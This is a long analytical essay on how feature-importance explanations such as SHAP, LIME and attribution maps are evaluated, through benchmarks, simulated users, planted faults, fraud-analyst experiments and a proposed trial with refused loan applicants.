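These results make it plausible that researchers could tune a method to a score without learning what anyone needs from it, but they don't show that this usually happens. Zhou and Shah wrote the paper partly to ask why most researchers chose a notion of importance first and calculated scores afterwards, instead of optimising the scores openly. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) had already tried optimising scores by direct search.

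The ease of optimisation also weakens the comparison with ImageNet. A classifier can't search for the highest-scoring answer because it doesn't have the correct label of a test photograph, whereas an explanation method has everything it needs to calculate $\kappa$ and $\sigma$. Zhou and Shah point out that tests with planted clues don't have this weakness, because the test's builder has information that the method lacks.

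### What explanation researchers publish

Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 617 papers and found many new methods and faithfulness tests but few user studies. One would expect this pattern if automatic scores were steering explanation research. They also found that 74% of the papers compared their work with existing methods.

The survey is limited as evidence about feature importance, because only 18% of its papers were mainly about feature attribution or saliency maps. The language model that labelled the papers also recorded only what they claimed, not whether the claims were true. The researchers checked just 25 of the model's answers, so its true rate of agreement with them could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 96%, and 25 answers are far too few to judge its accuracy on any one question. The survey's stated range is 2023 and 2024, but it also includes papers from the 2025 ICLR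 conference.

The figures for individual conferences allow a rough look at change over time:

| Share of papers | NeurIPS, 2023 to 2024 | ICML, 2023 to 2024 | ICLR, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim to test faithfulness | 49% to 52% | 58% to 53% | 63% to 61% |
| Claim to include a user study | 11% to 11% | 11% to 9% | 11% to 11% |
| Mainly about feature attribution | 18% to 11% | 24% to 25% | 15% to 15% |
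| Mainly about mechanistic interpretability | 18% to 23% | 8% to 17% | 20% to 30% |

There was no clear sign that faithfulness tests were becoming more common or that user studies were disappearing. But a single year is too short to rule out a slow trend, and any narrowing may have happened earlier. Mechanistic interpretability, which studies the computations inside a network, took a growing share at all three conferences. Benchmarks for feature-importance methods don't score this work, but that evidently didn't stop researchers from moving into it.

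The survey credits 76% of papers with a practical use, which counts against the steering claim. The criterion was fairly strict, because a paper had to claim to show an effect through experiments, such as debugging a model, improving its performance or finding spurious correlations. If these claims are sound, researchers have neglected practical goals much less than the steering argument suggests. But an experiment in which explanations improve a model's accuracy would meet this criterion, even if it involved no user.

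Suraj Srinivas, who co-wrote the survey, is less impressed by such claims. In *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods* (2026), he recalls that papers often mentioned critical applications or user trust, but he saw very few real demonstrations. In 2023 he helped organise a workshop specifically for applications, and was surprised by how few papers on applications it received. Reviewers' insistence on benchmark scores doesn't easily explain this, since the organisers had asked for a different kind of work. Perhaps researchers had little applied work to submit because they expected other conferences to reject it, or perhaps they found it too difficult or expensive.

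### What practitioners do with the scores

Moshkovitz and colleagues also questioned 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods in a recent project. Twelve of them (35.3%) had checked the explanations with a quantitative metric, and four had run a user study. Fifteen (44.1%) did not know how to check an explanation's quality. Eight hadn't evaluated whether their explanations were correct, and five of these eight assumed the explanations were correct because they matched expectations.

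Moshkovitz and colleagues infer that practitioners ignore existing metrics because nobody has shown that these metrics matter to practical work. That is possible, but none of the published questions was about why people avoided metrics. Those who didn't know how to check quality may not have known which metric to use, and might have welcomed a standard one. The sample is also small, and about 71% of participants worked in universities, so it is weak evidence about practitioners in hospitals or banks.

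The answers show little sign that users have settled on a few winning methods. Twenty-four of the 34 respondents had used feature attribution, and they named 16 different techniques. Their use could still be narrow in another way, because all 16 techniques could serve the same goal.

### Other reasons for the same pattern

Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest that user studies are rare because they cost more and take longer than automatic scores, though they describe their evidence as anecdotal. If they are right, researchers would avoid such studies even without fixed benchmarks.

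Reviewing habits probably also matter. User studies are more common at conferences on human-computer interaction. In much smaller samples from a computer vision conference and a language processing conference in 2025, between 19% and 20% of explanation papers claimed to include one, roughly twice the share in the main survey. Cost alone doesn't easily explain these differences, because a study costs about the same wherever it is published. If reviewers demand high scores, that would support the claim that benchmarks steer research, but a preference for new methods over careful tests of old ones would produce much the same pattern, and changing the benchmark would not remove that preference.

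Software influences which methods people use. Eighteen of the 34 respondents chose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and 16 because it was popular. Only 10 said rigorous research supported it. A method with a good software package could therefore spread without winning any benchmark, as permutation importance did.

### How much of the claim holds?

There is good historical evidence that benchmark scores became a condition of publication in machine learning as a whole and helped to concentrate research. Computing power, data and money also contributed, and benchmarks sometimes helped unpopular ideas to succeed. Researchers clearly publish many new feature-importance methods and seldom test them on people. It is plausible that benchmarks caused this, but nobody seems to have compared accepted papers with rejected ones or tracked how methods changed after a particular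 score became popular.

For a benchmark to steer research, most researchers must also accept it, and Srinivas complains that explanation research has never agreed on one. Researchers who can choose among many conflicting scores are under little pressure from any one of them. A whole family of similar scores is more likely to steer research, since so many scores are computed by removing features and measuring the change in output. A researcher can choose freely among these tests without ever having to ask whether a borrower could use her method to get a loan. But if researchers avoid trials with borrowers because of the cost, abandoning benchmarks would make methods harder to compare without producing many more trials.

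## How can a method be tested on a concrete goal without human subjects?

If trials with borrowers cost too much, a cheaper test that is still based on the borrower's question would help. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) proposes one in which a learning algorithm replaces each participant. (Chen and Johnson's team is not the one that compared the interventional and observational versions of SHAP.) A researcher can run the simulation for many methods and then recruit people to try only the promising ones.

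### How a simulated user works

The researcher first states the use as a question with a correct answer, such as "Will the output rise if I raise this feature?" She then takes three steps:

1. Generate many cases. Each contains exactly what a participant would receive, such as the input, the model's output and the attributions, together with the correct answer.
2. Train an algorithm to predict the answer from the rest. This corresponds to the practice round of a human study, in which participants learn from feedback.
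3. Measure the algorithm's accuracy on new cases.

She repeats this for every explanation method, and once with no explanation. If $u$ is the correct answer and $E$ the explanation, the useful quantity is

$$\text{Gain}(E) = \text{accuracy from } (x, f(x), E) - \text{accuracy from } (x, f(x)),$$

where she leaves out $f(x)$ if the output is what the user has to predict.

Nobody tells the algorithm how to use the explanation. Some earlier simulations used a hand-written rule, such as changing the feature with the largest attribution, so a bad result could be due to the rule rather than the explanation. The recourse experiments of Bilodeau and colleagues have this weakness because they take the advice directly from an attribution's sign.

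High accuracy proves that the explanation contains the answer in some form, but low accuracy may only mean that the algorithm failed to learn. When Chen and colleagues changed how their neural network combined 100 rows of data, its accuracy with SHAP fell from 99.8% to 57.9%. It recovered to 99.5% with 4.5 times as much training data.

### Predicting the model's output

In the simplest use case, the user receives one person's census record and an explanation, and predicts the model's output. For comparison, Chen and colleagues used human results from an earlier study by Hase and Bansal. That study tested LIME and Anchors, a method that gives conditions under which the prediction rarely changes.

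| Explanation | Simulated user, 16 training cases | Simulated user, 1,000 training cases | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 94.2% | 100% | 81.9% |
| Anchors | 89.2% | 93.7% | 75.8% |
| None | 82.3% | 88.7% | 70.7% |

The order is the same for people and for simulated users, although among people only LIME's advantage over no explanation was statistically significant. But the LIME explanation included LIME's own estimate of the model's output, which a simulated user could copy. When simulated users had only LIME's weights, their accuracy was 96.3%. With SHAP it was 99.3%, because completeness lets a user add the attributions to the baseline output to get the model's output.

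This version of the task therefore rewards completeness even when the user does not need it. Predicting the model's output is also an odd goal, because whoever computes the attributions has to run the model and could just report the output. Colin and colleagues avoided this problem by testing people on new images without showing them the maps.

### Advising on a change, and finding a fault in the data

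The second use is close to the borrower's question. Chen and colleagues created 10,000 models with two features, each trained on a different surface of the form

$$30 \pm \big[(x_1 - a)^2 - (x_2 - b)^2\big],$$

with $a$ and $b$ drawn at random between 10 and 15. The user has to say whether raising $x_2$ would raise the output. Each case has its own model, so a simulated user can't memorise where one particular surface rises. The human participants, recruited on Mechanical Turk, thought they were judging whether a longer piece of furniture would cost more.

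The third use is debugging. Chen and colleagues took census data and set the ages of some high earners to the average of 38, as a careless analyst might do with missing values. Each case contained up to 1,000 rows with a model's outputs and attributions, and the user had to say whether the model's training data had this fault.

Both experiments included a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each feature, so that the height of each curve serves as an attribution. There were 20 people for each explanation in each experiment. The simulated users in the table trained on 1,000 cases for the first task and received 1,000 rows per case for the second:

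| Explanation | Raising a feature: simulated user | Raising a feature: people | Wrong ages: simulated user | Wrong ages: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% | 100% | 67.4% |
| GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% | 100% | 64.4% |
| None | 60.3% | 48.6% | 67.3% | 40.7% |

LIME does well on the first task because its coefficients approximate the slope near the input. SHAP has the problem Bilodeau and colleagues identified, which is that it can give a feature the same attribution at two inputs that call for opposite advice. For example, on the surface $30 + (x_1 - a)^2 - (x_2 - 12.5)^2$, SHAP gives $x_2$ the same attribution at 12 and at 13, but raising $x_2$ a little increases the output at 12 and reduces it at 13.

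LIME was the best method for advising on a change, but SHAP did better on the debugging task. SHAP helped people find wrong ages, while people using LIME did no better than guessing. SHAP did not help people judge the effect of a change. Both differences between LIME and SHAP were statistically significant among the human participants. This supports Hancox-Li and Kumar's claim that rankings can differ between purposes, although the two tasks also used different data and displays, so the purpose may not be the only cause.

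### How well do simulated users stand in for people?

In all three uses, the methods that gave simulated users a large advantage also helped people most. Small advantages didn't carry over to people. When judging the effect of a change, simulated users did slightly better with SHAP than with no explanation, but people did slightly worse. Chen and colleagues advise researchers to ignore such small differences and not to use a simulated user's accuracy to predict human accuracy.

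The simulations also helped to design the human study. With SHAP, simulated users found the wrong ages 63.2% of the time from one row, 84% from ten rows and 99.8% from 100. Chen and colleagues therefore gave people plots of 1,000 rows.

In a further experiment, reported in the appendix, Chen and colleagues simulated users who had to detect whether a dog-breed classifier had learned from wrong labels. Accuracy was above 95% with the classifier's prediction, but only 50% to 65% with attribution maps. People in an earlier study had also relied on the predictions. Chen and colleagues left this experiment out of the main text because the maps did badly, but a simulation is just as useful when it correctly predicts that a method will fail.

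A simulation can't show how people will misread an explanation, because the algorithm learns only from feedback and never reads the instructions. In a pilot, Chen and colleagues told participants that a positive score meant the measurement contributed to a high price. Several took this to mean that increasing the measurement would increase the price, so the researchers shortened the instructions.

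This gap could matter to the credit applicant. An algorithm could recover the slopes by dividing each gradient-times-input attribution by its input, and so give her the right advice. But if she read the same attributions as a ranking, she would not get her loan.

### Finding a fault that nobody has mentioned

The simulated user in the debugging task learned from labelled examples of the fault it had to find, but an engineer usually has no such examples. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) describe an engineer who receives a network for detecting knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the X-ray. They wanted to know whether explanations would alert her to this.

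They used hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and planted a signal (a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) in one class of images. To check whether a network relied on the signal, they added it to images that the network had put in other classes. They called the network faulty if more than 85% of these images switched to the signal's class, and sound if fewer than 10% switched for every signal and class.

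They then compared attribution maps using structural similarity, a score that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. For the tag on hand X-rays, the scores were:

| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network on tagged images, and a map that marks only the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Sound network on tagged images, and a map that marks only the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
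| Faulty and sound networks, both on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The maps mark the tag fairly well when the network relies on it, but they also mark it when the network does not use it. For the gradient on dog photographs, the similarity was even higher for the network that did not use the tag (0.76) than for the one that relied on it (0.71). With the blurred background, every method did poorly even when the tester knew what to look for.

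The last row represents an engineer who has only untagged images. Adebayo and colleagues argue that a high score here means she would get no warning, and they conclude that none of the methods reliably gives one. But by their guide, the scores of 0.35 to 0.39 count as weak similarity, so most of the maps differed between the two networks. The score alone doesn't show whether the engineer could interpret the difference, which might be especially hard if two sound networks would differ as much.

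Their study of 200 people is more informative. Participants rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Among those not warned about spurious signals, the median rating of a faulty classifier was 3 with SmoothGrad and 4 with no explanation. Both groups gave a sound classifier a median of 4. SmoothGrad may therefore have raised some doubt, but a rating of 3 is the middle of the scale and would not stop a release. Only one group gave a faulty classifier a median below 3. That group had been warned and used TCAV, which measures a network's sensitivity to a concept the user chooses and so can't help an engineer who doesn't think to test for a tag.

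### Information that people cannot see

These ratings don't show whether the maps lacked the information or people failed to notice it. To separate the two, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues trained a classifier to judge from a single explanation whether a network was faulty (*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, 2022). For each planted artefact, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound networks on computer-drawn shapes. They trained the classifier on 70 networks of each kind and tested it on the other 30.

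With Integrated Gradients, it was right 72% to 83% of the time on flat shapes, depending on the artefact, and at least 98.7% of the time on three-dimensional ones. It was almost as accurate on three-dimensional images that contained no artefact and belonged to unaffected classes. Cardozo and colleagues found nothing in these maps that would alert a person.

They also show that the similarity scores barely separate perfect explanations from noise. In a test with invented explanations, maps of pure noise scored 0.965 for similarity to the correct map, and perfect maps scored 1.000. But their classifier did no better than guessing when given the noise maps.

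These results show that the maps contain information about the fault, but not that an engineer could use it. The classifier learned from 70 networks with the same fault it had to detect, and someone looking for an unknown fault has no such collection. The classifier may also have detected a side effect of training on altered images rather than the networks' reliance on the artefact. Cardozo and colleagues suggest that the artefact may change how a network processes unrelated classes.

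### Trojans, and a comparison with a blank map

A trojan is a fault that someone plants in a network by training it to misbehave whenever an input contains a particular trigger. In 2023, Casper and colleagues tested 16 attribution methods on images that contained such a trigger. The correct map was 1 on the trigger and 0 elsewhere, and they measured how far each method's map was from this on average. They compared the methods with an edge detector, which ignores the network, and a blank map of zeros.

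Most methods usually beat the edge detector. Only one, an occlusion method, consistently beat the blank map.

This result sounds worse than it is. If the trigger covers 5% of the image, a blank map has an average error of 0.05. A map with the value 1 on the trigger and 0.1 everywhere else has an error of $0.95 \times 0.1 = 0.095$, so it scores worse than the blank map, although anyone looking at it would spot the trigger. A map that marks only a single pixel of the trigger scores better than the blank map. The average error therefore doesn't measure whether an engineer would find the trojan. She would also need an image containing the trigger, which she may not have if she doesn't know the trojan exists.

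### Is attribution better than looking at examples?

Casper also makes a more general argument against attribution:

1. An attribution can only show which features of a particular input influenced the model.
2. An engineer can learn the same thing by looking at how the model handles test inputs and noting which features go with which outputs.
3. So attribution is useful only if it beats this simpler method, and researchers should test whether it does.

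He knew of no study that had made the comparison. Nguyen and colleagues had come close when they compared attribution maps with similar training images, but their participants judged individual labels and didn't look for faults in the model.

The test with wrong ages is some evidence against Casper. Simulated users given 1,000 rows and the model's outputs but no attributions were right 67.3% of the time, compared with 100% for those who also had SHAP. People's accuracy rose from 40.7% without SHAP to 67.4% with it. But these gains may only show that the users without SHAP were a weak baseline. Chen and colleagues had set the ages of 30% of the high earners to 38, so an analyst could have found the fault without attributions by counting how many high earners were exactly 38. The simulated users had the same ages but mostly failed to use them.

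The second step of Casper's argument also has an exception. Suppose that every X-ray with the disease in the test set has a hospital tag and no other X-ray does. The outputs then look the same whether the network relies on the tag or the disease, so the engineer can't tell which it uses by looking at examples. She could cover the tag and run the network again, but only if she suspects the tag, and an attribution map could give her a reason to. Attribution is most useful in this situation, so the false alarms that Adebayo and colleagues found are particularly damaging.

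Casper acknowledges one practical success, in which attributions for individual words helped people write texts that fooled a language classifier. This took a lot of human effort, and people could only search for variations on existing texts.

### Predicting a language model's answers

Language models can also explain their answers in words, so researchers have to compare attributions with these verbal explanations too. Hong and Roth (June 2026) used a simulated user for this comparison in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*. They gave three small open models a passage and a question about it, and collected an explanation of each model's answer. A second language model, the judge, then predicted the first model's answer to another question about the same passage, with or without the explanation.

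Hong and Roth turned attributions into sentences, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences", followed by the highest-ranked text. They compared these with two kinds of explanation by the model itself, a justification written after answering and step-by-step reasoning written before it. The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the share of answers that the judge predicted exactly, over 1,204 pairs of questions:

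| Explanation | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Highest-ranked word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Highest-ranked text, reworded by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Justification after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Reasoning before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

Reasoning helped most, and the highest-ranked sentence helped more than a justification. For Llama, the highest-ranked sentence added 16.9 points and a randomly chosen sentence only about 4.5, so the attribution method was selecting useful sentences. But the gains depended heavily on the judge. With a different judge, Llama's gain from the highest-ranked sentence fell to 3.9 points, while its gain from reasoning fell only to 17.9.

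The judge may also not have received the passage. Hong and Roth describe a judge that has it, but the prompts in their appendix contain only the questions, the first answer and the explanation. In one of their examples, the judge without an explanation gave a founding date of 1890 for an office that the passage apparently doesn't mention. If the judge never had the passage, an explanation could help just by quoting facts from it, which would explain why whole sentences helped and single words didn't. The highest-ranked sentence could still help more than a random one, because two questions about a passage often concern the same part of it.

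Two further results fit this interpretation. Llama's reasoning also helped the judge predict the other two models, by an average of 18.2 points, so most of its value was not specific to Llama. When Hong and Roth trained smaller models to imitate the original ones and tested them with the passage available, only step-by-step reasoning consistently helped. A fairer comparison would give the judge the passage every time, so that an explanation could help only by revealing something about the model.

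### How natural are planted faults?

People who build these tests plant faults they can verify, which tends to make the faults strong and simple. Adebayo and colleagues kept only networks that switched class on more than 85% of the images when the signal appeared. A real network might rely on a tag for a few difficult cases and otherwise use the bone. Chen and colleagues changed the ages of 30% of the high earners. The study they were reproducing reported 10%, but they chose 30% because it matched the study's plots better. At 10%, the accuracy of simulated users fell from 100% to 82.3% with SHAP and 75.2% with GAM, and it varied widely between runs.

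Some natural faults also have no specific location in the image. Adebayo and colleagues mention a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner. If a scanner slightly changes the whole image, a correct map has no particular region to highlight, and a method that finds every planted tag could still miss the fault. An engineer could make the test more realistic by planting weaker signals and signals that affect the whole image. She could also collect networks in which other people have already found natural faults, and give them to testers who don't know what those faults are.

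## How should a test with real users and a real goal be designed?

Tests with planted faults and simulated users can show that an explanation contains useful information, but not that it will help people make better decisions at work. Two experiments at one online retailer measured those decisions directly. Both used the same three fraud analysts and the same explanation methods, but differences in their design led to very different conclusions.

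### Two experiments with the same fraud analysts

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations of a model's scores helped a retailer's fraud analysts. The model, a type of random forest (a large collection of decision trees), scores each transaction for the risk of fraud. The system automatically approves low-risk transactions and rejects high-risk ones, and analysts review the uncertain cases.

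The analysts first reviewed 200 transactions with only the data, such as addresses and the history of the card. They then reviewed 200 with the model's score as well, and finally 900 with the score and an explanation. SHAP, LIME and TreeInterpreter, a method for tree models, each produced the explanations for 300 of those 900 transactions. Each explanation listed the six features with the largest attributions. Jesus and colleagues chose the transactions so that half were fraudulent.

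Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, repeated the experiment but made it more like the analysts' normal work:

- 15% of the transactions were fraudulent, which is the actual rate among those that analysts review.
- Analysts could escalate a suspicious transaction to a senior colleague instead of approving or rejecting it.
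- The main measure of correct decisions was the revenue lost through mistakes.
- Two extra groups of transactions came with placebo explanations. One listed random features, and the other listed irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.
- Each condition had 500 transactions.

| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Seconds, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Revenue lost, 2022 | Seconds, 2022 |
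|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data alone | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51.3 |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 10.0% | 65.6 |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 11.6% | 57.7 |
| With random features | – | – | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 |
| With irrelevant features | – | – | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62.2 |

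In 2021, the score made analysts faster but much less accurate, and explanations seemed to recover most of the lost accuracy. Amarasinghe and colleagues call this recovery statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues report that it was not. In 2022, the score made analysts both faster and more accurate. Adding explanations made no significant difference to accuracy or lost revenue, and explanations from SHAP and TreeInterpreter made analysts significantly slower.

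### Which changes mattered?

Amarasinghe and colleagues changed several things at once, so their experiment can't show how much each change mattered. But the effect of the fraud rate on accuracy is easy to estimate. If the analysts in 2021 had made mistakes at the same rates but with 15% fraud, their accuracy would have been about 77% with data alone, 72% with the score, and 78% to 80% with explanations. Explanations would then have beaten data alone, which came first in the actual experiment.

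The score would still have come last, so the fraud rate must also have affected the analysts' behaviour, or something else changed. Perhaps the score misled them in 2021 because the model had learned from data with much less fraud. That would explain why they caught only 25% of frauds with the score, compared with 36% without it, but not why they also rejected more honest customers. With only 200 transactions in each condition, some of these differences may be due to chance.

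The choice of measure matters too. If $v_i$ is the value of transaction $i$, Amarasinghe and colleagues calculate the share of revenue lost as

$$\text{Loss} = \frac{0.8\sum_{\text{honest, rejected}} v_i + 3\sum_{\text{fraud, approved}} v_i}{4\sum_{\text{honest}} v_i}.$$

An honest sale counts as four times its price because they estimate that the customer's later purchases will be worth another three times as much. Rejecting the sale costs 0.8 times its price, from a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the later purchases. Missing a fraud costs three times its price, since the retailer loses the goods, pays a surcharge and may attract more fraud. (The published formula gives this cost a negative sign, which would make missed fraud profitable, but the text makes the intention clear.)

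An analyst who approved everything would be right 85% of the time, more often than in any condition of the experiment, but would also lose the most revenue, 13.2% if all transactions had the same value. LIME had both the highest accuracy and the largest loss of revenue of all the conditions. The differences between LIME and the score alone were not significant, but they show how a researcher who measured only accuracy could pick the wrong method.

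The time savings depend on the ten minutes that Amarasinghe and colleagues add for each escalated transaction, an estimate based on conversations with the analysts. The score reduced escalations from 5.9% to 2.2% of transactions, which accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved per transaction. Without the added ten minutes, analysts took about 38 seconds with the score and between 42 and 49 seconds with the real explanations, so the explanations still slowed them down.

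Placebo explanations, which showed irrelevant features, slowed the analysts about as much as real explanations did, so the extra time probably went on reading the added material, regardless of its content. The analysts could tell the difference, because they were less confident with the placebos. They were sure of their decision 36% of the time with LIME and 24% with only the score. But greater confidence did not come with better decisions, so judging the explanations by a confidence questionnaire would have led to the wrong conclusion.

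The 2022 experiment still has weaknesses. The analysts saw the data alone first, then the score, then the explanations, so practice may explain some of the improvement with the score. Practice can't easily explain why the explanations slowed them down, because it should have made later reviews faster. Each condition contained only about 75 frauds. Analysts caught 49% of them with the score and 38% with SHAP, and even this difference was not significant. The experiment found no evidence that explanations help, but with so few frauds it could have missed a moderate benefit or harm.

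### A larger trial in 2026

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues fixed some of these problems in their study of Shapley values. The study had 37 participants and a randomised design, and the screen looked the same for every version, so only the attributions differed. Several of the researchers work for Feedzai, the fraud-detection company involved in both earlier experiments.

The odds of a correct decision were between 0.76 and 1.19 times the odds without an explanation, depending on the version, and none of these differences was significant. The odds of reporting greater confidence were up to 1.58 times as high. Both results match those of 2022.

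The margins of error are wide, however. For one typical version, the true ratio for accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7 to 1.5. If participants were right 80% of the time without help, a ratio of 1.5 would raise this to 86%. The trial also counted all mistakes equally, although the 2022 experiment showed that the best method can depend on whether methods are judged by accuracy or by lost revenue.

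### A trial for refused loan applicants

Amarasinghe and colleagues require a test to have a real task, real data, real users, and a comparison that isolates the effect of the explanation. A researcher who wants to meet these requirements has to make five choices, which the table applies to people whom a bank has refused a loan:

| Choice | Fraud experiment of 2022 | Trial with refused applicants |
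|---|---|---|
| User | The retailer's three analysts | People who still want the loan |
| Decision | Approve, reject or escalate | What to change before applying again |
| Data | Real transactions, 15% of them fraudulent | Their own applications and the model that refused them |
| Comparator | The score alone, and placebo explanations | The bank's usual refusal letter |
| Measure of success | Revenue lost through mistakes | Approval within six months, after a feasible change |

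The trial could run as follows:

1. Each applicant says what she could change within six months, and by how much.
2. The researcher assigns her at random to receive the usual letter or a letter with an explanation.
3. She makes whatever changes she chooses and may apply again.
4. The bank checks that the changes are real, and runs her new application through the model that refused her.
5. The researcher counts a success if the model now approves her.

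The fourth step prevents two kinds of false success. An applicant could get a loan by misreporting her income, or because the bank had relaxed its rules in the meantime, and neither would show that the letter helped.

In the credit example, a letter based on SHAP would point the applicant to $x_2$. A letter based on running the model on the changes she listed might be better, because it would tell her that one more unit of $x_1$ is enough. But she might ignore the letter, misread it, or find that $x_1$ is harder to change than she expected. The trial would measure all of this, which a calculation with the model would miss.

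The test should compare attributions with the best thing the applicant would otherwise receive. Amarasinghe and colleagues criticise an earlier study in which five anaesthetists predicted dangerously low oxygen levels during surgery. The anaesthetists did better with a model's predictions and SHAP explanations than with neither, but nobody tested the predictions alone, so the explanations may have contributed nothing. In the loan trial, a third group could receive general advice on reducing debt and saving, in a letter of the same length. If the advice worked equally well, the bank would not need attributions.

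### How much could an explanation help?

Before recruiting anyone, the researcher can work out whether there is much to gain. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose that she first list the possible actions, the possible states of the world, their probabilities, and the value of each action in each state. She then calculates how well an ideal decision-maker would do with all the available information, $R_X$, and with none of it, $R_\varnothing$. The most that any explanation could add is

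$$\Delta = R_X - R_\varnothing.$$

In the fraud example, the best policy without information about individual transactions is to approve everything, which loses 13.2% of revenue if the transactions have equal value. An analyst who made no mistakes would lose nothing, so $\Delta$ is at most 13.2 percentage points. The real analysts lost 8.9% with the score, so explanations could recover at most 8.9 points, and probably far fewer because the data don't fully separate fraud from honest sales.

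Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation computed from the input and the prediction cannot help an ideal decision-maker who already has both. Any benefit must therefore come from helping real people use information they would otherwise misuse or overlook. Fraud analysts may overlook little, but a refused applicant has much more to learn because she doesn't know how the bank's model uses her records.

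In the loan trial, the bank can calculate the limit by running its model on every combination of changes that each applicant said she could make. Suppose it finds that 40% of applicants have no feasible way to pass. Then no letter could succeed with more than 60% of applicants. If the usual letter already succeeds with 50%, even a perfect explanation could add only 10 percentage points.

### How many people would the trial need?

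Suppose the researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 50% to 60%. She accepts a 5% risk of announcing a difference when there is none. With $p_1$ and $p_2$ as the two success rates, the usual approximation for the number of people in each group is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2} \approx \frac{7.85 \times 0.49}{0.01} \approx 385,$$

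and a slightly more cautious version gives about 390. Two letters would therefore need 780 people, and a third would need another 390. Halving the difference makes the trial four times as large, so detecting a rise from 50% to 55% takes about 1,560 people per group.

Even these numbers are optimistic, because many refused applicants may never apply again. If only 40% do, success rates of 50% and 60% among them become 20% and 24% of everyone who received a letter. Detecting that difference takes about 1,680 people per group. Counting only those who apply again could save money but would bias the result. A letter that discouraged everyone with a weak application would look successful because only strong applicants came back.

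The fraud experiments needed few participants because each analyst could review hundreds of transactions. A refused applicant gets one letter and produces one result, so a test with applicants would need more participants. The researcher could get faster results by asking each applicant what she plans to change and running the model on her application with those changes. That would show whether she understood the letter, but not whether she could carry out the plan.

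### Who should choose the goal?

The trial measures success from the applicant's point of view, and other people would choose different measures. A lender wants loans that borrowers repay, and might not want a letter that helps people raise their scores without becoming safer borrowers. A regulator may want to know whether the stated reasons are true and whether the model discriminates.

These goals can favour different letters. Suppose one letter gets 60 out of 100 applicants approved, and 12 of them later fail to repay. Another gets 55 out of 100 approved, and 3 fail to repay. The first letter is better if success means getting a loan, but the second is better, by 52 applicants to 48, if success also means repaying it. An applicant might agree with the lender that repayment should count once she considers what a default would do to her. The regulator could not learn from either measure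 whether the letter concealed the use of race.

The fraud experiment's main measure also reflects a choice of goal, because it counts a wrongly rejected customer only as lost revenue for the retailer. Honest customers would want as few wrongful rejections as possible. LIME did worst on the retailer's measure but had the lowest rate of wrongful rejections, at 8.0% compared with 12.0% for the score alone. These differences may be due to chance, but they show that the same data can give opposite rankings for two groups.

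Hancox-Li and Kumar ask researchers to involve the people whom automated decisions affect, especially those with the least power, in designing explanations. They argue that data scientists are unlikely to have had experiences similar to these people's, and suggest that studies with marginalised groups could reveal harms that others would miss. In the loan trial, refused applicants could help decide which changes count as feasible, what counts as success and how long to wait for it. If the bank decided alone, it might count moving to a cheaper area as feasible for a parent who can't change her child's school.

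Hancox-Li and Kumar acknowledge that participation does not solve every problem. Applicants may disagree with one another, and the bank still controls the model and can ignore their advice. It would also be hard to find people who were too discouraged to keep applying. A reasonable compromise is to choose the main measure together with applicants and publish it before the trial starts. The researcher can then also report repayment and any differences between groups, but cannot pick the most flattering result afterwards.

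The goal can change even within a single organisation. The fraud analysts said in interviews that managers often tell them what to prioritise, and that the required speed depends on the time of year. A method that suits a quiet month might be too slow during the November sales.

### Are such trials worth the cost?

These trials vary a great deal in how much time and money they take. At the average times reported, all 3,500 reviews in the 2022 experiment took about 60 hours, including the ten minutes added for each escalation. Getting access to a retailer's data, model and staff was probably harder. The loan trial would take at least six months and hundreds of people, so it makes sense to use simulated users first to eliminate letters that contain no usable advice.

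Trials are also hard to generalise from. The two fraud experiments disagreed even though they had the same analysts, retailer and methods. A defender of fixed benchmarks would be partly right to say that trials are as sensitive to their design as removal tests are to the baseline. But a researcher can base a trial's design on facts about the real task, such as what share of the retailer's transactions are fraudulent and whether analysts can escalate them. For most removal tests, no such fact determines the right baseline, because nobody has said what the explanation is for.

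Some choices in a trial are still uncertain. The cost of missing a fraud, set at three times the sale, is an estimate based on what the analysts said. If the true figure were below about 1.7 times the sale and all transactions had the same value, mistakes made with LIME would cost less than those made with the score alone. Researchers should therefore report how the result changes with such estimates.

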